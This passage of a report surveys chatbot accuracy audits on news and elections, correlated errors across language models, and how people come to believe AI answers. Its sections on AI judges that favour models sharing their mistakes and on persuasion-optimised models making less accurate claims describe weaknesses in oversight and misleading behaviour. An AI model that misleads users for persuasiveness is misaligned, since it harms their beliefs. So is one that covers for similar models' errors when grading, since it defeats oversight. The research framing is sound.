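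| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, six chatbots | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Answers | About 75% debunked the story |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Voters' questions, seven chatbots | Dewey Square Group, for IFPG | Answers on how to vote | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |

### News questions judged by journalists

For its first study, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service) access to its website. According to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*, it asked them about 100 of its news stories, and journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers. The journalists found a significant problem in 51% of answers and at least a minor problem in about 90%. Advanced Television's *Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers citing the BBC introduced a factual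 error, and that 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles differed from the original or did not exist.

In the EBU study, 22 broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same assistants. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not chosen for difficulty. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them, and counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Significant problems were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

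Without Gemini, the overall rate of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, mostly because it gave no sources or gave sources that did not support its claims. But the journalists faulted Gemini least often on factual accuracy, excluding quotations, in 94 of 675 answers (14%), compared with 16% to 20% for the others. Publishers who want correct credit would therefore rank the assistants differently from readers who want accurate facts.

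The problems clustered on certain questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question drew about 90 answers, so if problems had been spread randomly across questions, nearly all the rates would have been within ten points of the average. Many errors are therefore probably tied to the question and would recur if it were asked again, although the study did not give an assistant the same prompt repeatedly. Outdated facts were among the most common errors. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

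The judges had a stake in the result, because public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. But the EBU's report includes enough of the answers for readers to check many of the judgments themselves.

The BBC also compared its own 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be explained by chance. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way, and somewhat wider after accounting for the four assistants answering the same questions. Two changes in method also affect the comparison, in opposite directions. The first round used mostly paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may hide some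 improvement. But the BBC had to choose the second-round questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, where assistants do worst.

ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the study came out in October 2025. EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said the team was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have followed.

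### How much of NewsGuard's increase came from answering more

NewsGuard tests chatbots only with prompts about claims it already knows to be false, so its rates do not estimate how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions. In June 2024 it gave ten chatbots nearly 600 prompts about Russian propaganda, and they repeated the propaganda about a third of the time, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. Some of the prompts imitated a malign actor asking for help writing disinformation. The companies did not respond to NewsGuard's request for comment, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024).

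Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts on which chatbots repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. In the same year, as the EBU notes, the share that got no answer fell from 31% to zero. The other rows of this table follow by arithmetic, if every answer either repeated the claim or debunked it:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
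| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers | 26% | 35% |

If the chatbots had answered every prompt with their 2024 accuracy, they would have repeated the claim on 26% of prompts. By that estimate, about half of the increase came from answering more prompts. The other half may not mean that they became less accurate, because they may have declined the hardest prompts in 2024. If they got 55% of those prompts wrong once they started answering them, that would explain the whole increase, even if their accuracy on the other prompts stayed the same.

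The chatbots answered more prompts than a year before, giving 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones per 100 prompts. This is a small net loss under a scoring rule that deducts one point for a wrong answer, and a heavier penalty would make the loss larger.

Web search helped the chatbots answer but also exposed them to bad pages. Axios reports that they drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations. NewsGuard argued that the chatbots' reduced caution did the most damage during breaking news, when people are most likely to turn to them.

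### Election questions

In an early 2024 test by the AI Democracy Projects, experts rated half of the chatbots' answers to election questions inaccurate and 40% harmful. Meta's Llama 2 generated the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which is not legal anywhere in the United States. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its consumer product had mostly directed people to official sources when given the same prompts (CBS News, *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*).

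Two years later, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about politics, health and foreign affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52%, so the other three averaged about 31% if all four answered the same number of questions. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the election answers failed. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these figures also reflect that model's mistakes. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

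A later Forum AI study of eight models found an error in almost 40% of election answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The set of models had changed, so this does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell. The chatbots did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about candidates. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

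IFPG's rates from October 2026 are much lower. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a step. Across all questions, including those on candidates and controversies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim.

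Error rates varied widely between products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) averaged about 7%. Claude gave a user in Michigan deadlines for online and mail registration that were too late, so a voter who relied on the answer might have missed the real ones.

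Anthropic told NPR that IFPG had collected part of its data through the channel for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Meta had raised much the same objection in 2024, and OpenAI raised it against Full Fact. The objection is reasonable, but IFPG had compared Claude's answers through the two channels and said the results were similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still refining them.

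The lowest error rate comes from States United, an American group that works on elections. When the group repeated its test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of both models had dropped to zero, according to CyberScoop. But the answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its lists for governors' primaries, and States United's *AI and Elections* found that the platforms directed voters to their state's official website less than half the time. If missing candidates had counted as errors, ChatGPT's error rate for those lists would have been near 90% instead of zero.

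### Why the rates range so widely

Most of these audits count whole answers rather than individual claims, and a long answer has more chances to fail. If 3% of a chatbot's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 15 claims has a 37% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.97¹⁵), which is close to Forum AI's figure. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR cites, counted individual claims in Google's AI Overviews and found that about one in nine had no support in the cited sources. Most of these unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction contained fabrications, so the share of false claims may be quite different from one in nine.

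The kind of question matters at least as much. The best chatbots got about 95% right in Stanford HAI's multiple-choice test, which did not rate the context or sources they gave. Voting rules differ by state and change between elections, so outdated pages are a common source of error. In the Brennan Center's study, chatbots resisted conspiracy theories, but 32.5% of responses contained at least one factual error, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Mundo Now also reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, tested six models and found an average gap of 16% between English and Spanish performance on some general questions.

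### Which way the rates are moving

Repeated tests by the same auditor are better evidence of change than comparisons between different audits, which were The Next Web's basis for writing in May 2026 that error rates had not improved in a year. The BBC found significant problems less often when it repeated its test, and the factual errors that States United had found were gone in its follow-up. In NewsGuard's series, false claims and correct debunkings both became more common as the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Overall, chatbots seem to have become more accurate on ordinary questions while also attempting more questions that they get wrong. The evidence is thin, since the BBC comparison covers about six months and the States United follow-up covers three states.

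Companies also fix the errors that auditors show them, so repeating the same test can overstate the improvement. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing's AI summaries had failed on, those queries stopped producing a summary. Google said it had also updated some of its responses.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

An error rate does not measure whether people would do better without the chatbot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the alternative has to be considered, since most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. He added that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

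NPR and NewsGuard tested that alternative directly in July 2026. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. The six chatbots tested and Google's AI Overview all rejected that premise.

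An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard. Some of the other answers were muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

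For the comparison, NPR counted a page of search results as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, though they still debunked a majority of the stories. Google's summaries debunked most of them, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

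Both rules are lenient. A results page with one accurate link among several false ones passes, even though a hurried reader may click on a false one. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers also avoids the worst category, though the same reader might stop before the sixth paragraph. In this test, a patient reader was more likely to find some challenge to the false story in a chatbot's answer than on a results page, but 15 stories, all in English, are not enough to establish how large that advantage is in general.

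Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links and that such queries are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Because the queries are rare, the test can show only so much about everyday use, but the EBU used common searches and still found many errors. Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Anthropic said that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in failed answers than in successful ones.

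The fair comparison for a chatbot depends on the question. Someone checking a foreign rumour would otherwise have a page of links of mixed quality, and the chatbot does well against that. But a registration deadline is on the state's own website, so a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is a poor substitute. None of these audits had judges rate news articles and AI answers blind, by the same rules, as a fair comparison with journalists would require. The EBU concedes that all news organisations occasionally make errors of the kind it counted, but points out that they have procedures for correcting them.

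Users can also ask a chatbot to review its answer, which they can't do with a page of links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that when he asks a chatbot to go back over the evidence and the sources, the second answer is usually better. If better sources exist, such a request may correct some errors that repeating the question would reproduce.

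## When different AI systems make the same mistake

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a second chatbot. This check works well if the two systems tend to fail on different questions. If they give the same wrong answers, the second chatbot will only confirm the mistake.

### Correlated errors and high error rates

The errors of two systems are correlated if one system is more likely to be wrong on the questions that the other gets wrong. If each system has an error rate of *e* and the correlation is *r*, then:

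SHARE OF QUESTIONS BOTH GET WRONG = *e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

If two systems are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent (*r* = 0), both are wrong on 1% of questions. At a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4%, so when one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time instead of 10%.

A high error rate is a separate problem from correlated errors. If two systems are each wrong on 40% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of questions, but knowing that one was wrong on a question doesn't help predict whether the other was.

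The user's chance of noticing an error also depends on whether both systems give the same wrong answer. Suppose the pair with the correlation of 0.6 does so on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. When the two systems agree, they are then wrong about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, the figure would be 0.4%, about a tenth as high. The second opinion still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent. If both systems have persistent errors on the same questions, asking the second is no better than asking the first one three times.

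### How many independent sources a group is worth

Averaging the answers of several systems reduces random error less if their errors are correlated. If each pair in a group of *n* systems has a correlation of *r*, the group is worth only this many independent systems:

EFFECTIVE NUMBER = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of *n* systems have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the systems count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent systems. The denominator is the design effect, which also reduces the value of repeated questions in an audit. Five systems whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent systems. Adding more systems brings the effective number closer to 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand systems would count as less than 1.7.

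*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

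All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, so comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors. On the other 22, their wrong answers differed. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But by the same measure, human panels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three sets of items.

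Other studies from 2026 found similarly low numbers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The values marked as implied follow from the formula:

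| Systems | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 32 judges | Comparing sentences | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 21 judges | Checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 15 small models | Rough numerical estimates | 0.64 to 0.83 | 1.2 to 1.5 (implied) |
| 3 large models | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 (implied) |

(Spiro gives 1.3 for the last row.) Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters share no false belief. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't.

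Agreement between models is evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for all majority votes. But this is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes further than these figures support when it warns that agreement between model families is not itself evidence of correctness. It is a small study in which GPT-4.1 and Claude shared some confident errors.

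### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

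Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. These ties explain only a small part of the overlap. On the Hugging Face questions, typical pairs with neither a company nor an architecture in common agreed about 40% of the time. A shared company added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Someone who switches to another company's chatbot therefore gains less independence than they might expect.

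More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these ties. Models may be converging on the same false beliefs, but the tests themselves may explain some of the agreement. Accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will choose the same correct option and the test will mark them all wrong. Both leaderboards use versions of MMLU, the test in which an audit found errors in about 6.5% of the questions.

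Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

SIMILARITY = (OBSERVED AGREEMENT − CHANCE AGREEMENT) / (1 − CHANCE AGREEMENT)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Wrong answer keys could still explain some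 of it.

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate the overlap, because two models that both choose C when they are unsure will share wrong answers even if they have no false belief in common. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended on one very small model.

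Shared errors also affect audits that use an AI judge, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the chatbot will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Such an audit may miss the errors that are most common across models.

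### Similar answers without shared errors

Models can also resemble each other on questions that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each prompt from every model. Replies from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average for similarity in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases in their product descriptions for phone cases.

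In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the original study compared its results only with replies to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. When they compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. Neither study collected replies from people, who may also think of rivers, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

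These results do not measure correlated error, because comparing time to a river is not a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested whether models that give similar replies also share more wrong answers. It covered 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and measured how similar their open-ended replies were in meaning. It then scored each pair of models on shared wrong answers across ten other tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar replies scored 0.141, and the pairs with the least similar replies scored 0.139.

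Patterns in the wording were more informative. Tieman and Markou compressed two models' replies together, since text with shared patterns compresses to a smaller size, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Pairs of models with the fewest shared patterns scored 0.086 for shared wrong answers, about half the score of pairs with the most (0.167). This is only a correlation, and it was modest after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

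Their results also show that 2026 models still share errors more often than expected by chance. The total overlap is larger than these scores suggest, because the chance level already accounts for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. The overlap also varies between models. In *HalluScore* (2026), the questions on which two large Qwen models hallucinated overlapped by 70%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. GPT-5 hallucinated on fewer questions, which may partly explain the low figure. *HalluScore* also counts the questions on which both models fail, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both fail choose the same wrong answer. A stronger model could therefore share fewer failures with other models but agree with them more often on the wrong answer when both fail.

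### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious cause is shared training text. Developers collect much of it from the same web, so their models learn the same myths and have the same gaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems, and the models erred in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that don't exist. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. Both studies suggest that shared training text is a cause, although neither comparison can separate its effect from that of everything else the models have in common.

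Some of these errors were probably common among people first. Spiro compared how far models and human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. Across subjects, the models' overestimates had a correlation of 0.87 with those people made before ChatGPT's release. With only five subjects, this could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the models had learned these errors from human writing.

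Shared methods are a second possible cause. Most developers use the same type of network and similar post-training. If raters everywhere prefer confident answers, their ratings will push different models toward similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their early analysis also suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models more varied.

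Models may also learn from each other's output. Jiang and colleagues name this as a possible reason for similar replies, but developers rarely publish enough about their training data to check. Kim and colleagues found a suspicious case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. A common origin would explain the match but so far remains a guess. (The experiment in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concerns a later stage, when varied models retrain on their collective output.)

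Finally, chatbots that search the web may retrieve the same pages. This may be why AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the baseless accusation against a candidate in Texas. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that the information these systems retrieve could make collective knowledge more uniform. None of these studies measured how often competing chatbots retrieve the same pages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

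### Whether a few dominant systems hide errors

People often discover a mistake because two sources disagree. If they replace varied sources with a few AI systems whose errors overlap, they will see fewer disagreements, and some mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this danger in groups of AI agents built on similar models, where agreement between the agents makes their shared errors look reliable. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) applies a similar argument by Messeri and Crockett to science, where researchers may think they are exploring many hypotheses while AI tools steer them all toward a few.

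Older sources shared errors too. Newspapers that print the same agency report repeat its mistakes, textbook writers copy from one another, and a search engine may show millions of people the same misleading page. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that mass media once had similar effects, but argues that the internet spread authority over knowledge more widely and that a few language models are concentrating it again. AI errors should therefore be compared with the errors of older sources, but none of these studies measured how strongly those were correlated. Kohli's human panels were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel, and Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But both figures describe individuals, and two newspapers that print the same agency report may be less independent than two people.

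Outsiders can spot a mistake more easily in an older source such as a newspaper, where rivals and experts can read the same page, than in a chatbot's answers. A chatbot repeats its mistake in many private conversations, mostly with people who asked because they didn't know the answer. Someone who already suspects a persistent error can still reproduce it easily.

Another reply is that a single shared error needs only one correction. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all employers use one algorithm to rank job applicants than in a market with many interacting algorithms. They concede that several algorithms of equal quality together provide better information than one, but point out that a single system could combine them. If this is feasible, it would remove the errors on which the algorithms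 differ but not the ones they share.

The reply applies less well to chatbots than to hiring, because several companies run separate models that share some errors. Users see many of the same errors they would see if there were only one model, but each company has to correct its own. If the errors come from web pages the chatbots retrieve, one published correction can work for all of them, as Full Fact's article on the fake Ryanair picture seems to have done. Correcting one web page may not be enough when an error comes from the training text, especially if the chatbot answers without searching.

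The concern also assumes that people adopt the errors. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, by following 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved toward the models' estimates, but no further than their general movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. People who know less about a subject have more reason to do so, and are less likely to recognise a shared mistake.

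## What people come to believe from AI answers

A chatbot's error affects the information environment only if people see it (exposure), take it as true (acceptance) and still believe it later (lasting belief). It spreads further if they then tell others (repetition). Suppose 120,000 people get the same wrong answer. If 70% accept it, 30% of those still believe it months later and 10% of those pass it on, then 25,200 people end up with a lasting false belief and 2,520 of them repeat it. These percentages are invented, but experiments give some idea of the real ones.

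### Whether people check

The easiest way to check an answer is to open one of its sources. In a British survey reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, who lose money when readers don't click.

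What people say they would click is weak evidence of what they actually click. Records of visits are better evidence, and they show that traffic to leading British publishers from links on other sites fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. That fall may have several causes, and clicks are only a rough measure of how often readers check AI answers, because some readers open a link out of interest and others check an answer with a separate search.

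Many people seem to judge an answer by the name of its source instead. In the same survey of 1,000 people, more than 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited, as Reeves (2026) reports in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*. That share fell to about 25% if they felt neutral about the source and 10% if they completely distrusted it. This rule is sensible if the answer reflects its source, but sourcing was the most common significant problem in the EBU's audit, so people can trust a wrong answer because it cites a broadcaster that never reported the claim.

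### How well people spot a wrong answer

People who don't check an AI's answer can judge it only by the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this. They showed 301 Americans answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant rated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right.

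When participants read the models' usual explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The models' internal confidence, which users don't see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. On the exam questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

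The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Participants trusted the long explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so overruling it did not make these participants, who lacked specialist knowledge, more accurate.

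Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Today's models are right more often on everyday questions, which makes the same level of trust more reasonable. Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence may also help, because participants responded strongly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations worded this way, people's trust followed accuracy more closely. Such wording would do little about a persistent error that the model gives with high confidence, because the answer would still sound confident.

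### How people learn an AI's bias

A biased AI can also change how people judge cases it hasn't commented on. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their judgments chose it 65% of the time.

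The network amplified the bias because the human judgments were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with the same 3-point tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with that tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. With no reliable pattern to learn, the network did best by always giving the slightly more common answer.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they had seen any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. During the 300 trials with the network, their initial judgments averaged 56%, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61% in the last block. They made these judgments before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they were not simply copying it. Other groups saw answers from people, or got a false description of where the answers came from:

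| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant rise |

The label had a larger effect than the AI's more biased answers on whether people gave way in a disagreement. Both contributed to what people learned over time.

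A second experiment closely resembles the comparison between systems R and P. Participants estimated what share of moving dots was heading right. One algorithm overestimated the share by about 25 points on average, while another made random errors of the same average size. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, participants' average bias had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The random errors caused no detectable bias. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the biased algorithm, the average bias was 5.0 points and grew with each block of trials.

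People also learned from an algorithm that was always right. It reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and they were well aware of its influence. They believed the biased algorithm had influenced them less, although it had influenced them just as much. An AI that is usually right but persistently wrong on a few subjects could therefore improve people's judgment overall while giving them false beliefs on those subjects. But these were quick visual judgments, and people may be more careful with facts they can look up.

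### Persuasive answers are often less accurate

Chatbots instructed to persuade people can change their political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. On average, the conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. This suggests that AI summaries in search results, which people read without a conversation, have less influence per reader than conversations do.

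Giving many facts and pieces of evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use this strategy and 78% of the time otherwise. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training a model to choose the replies most likely to persuade also reduced accuracy, but by less.

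False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. More likely, models made more mistakes as they tried to supply more facts. If so, developers could make models less accurate without intending to deceive anyone, for example by rewarding answers that users find convincing.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers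 limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted AI. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had little sense of which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

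Together with the findings on long explanations, this suggests that a detailed answer is convincing partly because it is detailed. Chatbots often give long answers even when nobody has asked them to persuade. But these experiments measured opinions on policy, which aren't always true or false, so they don't show how many people would accept a wrong date or dosage.

### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

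Chatbots can also weaken people's false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The dialogues reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, even among people with deeply held beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

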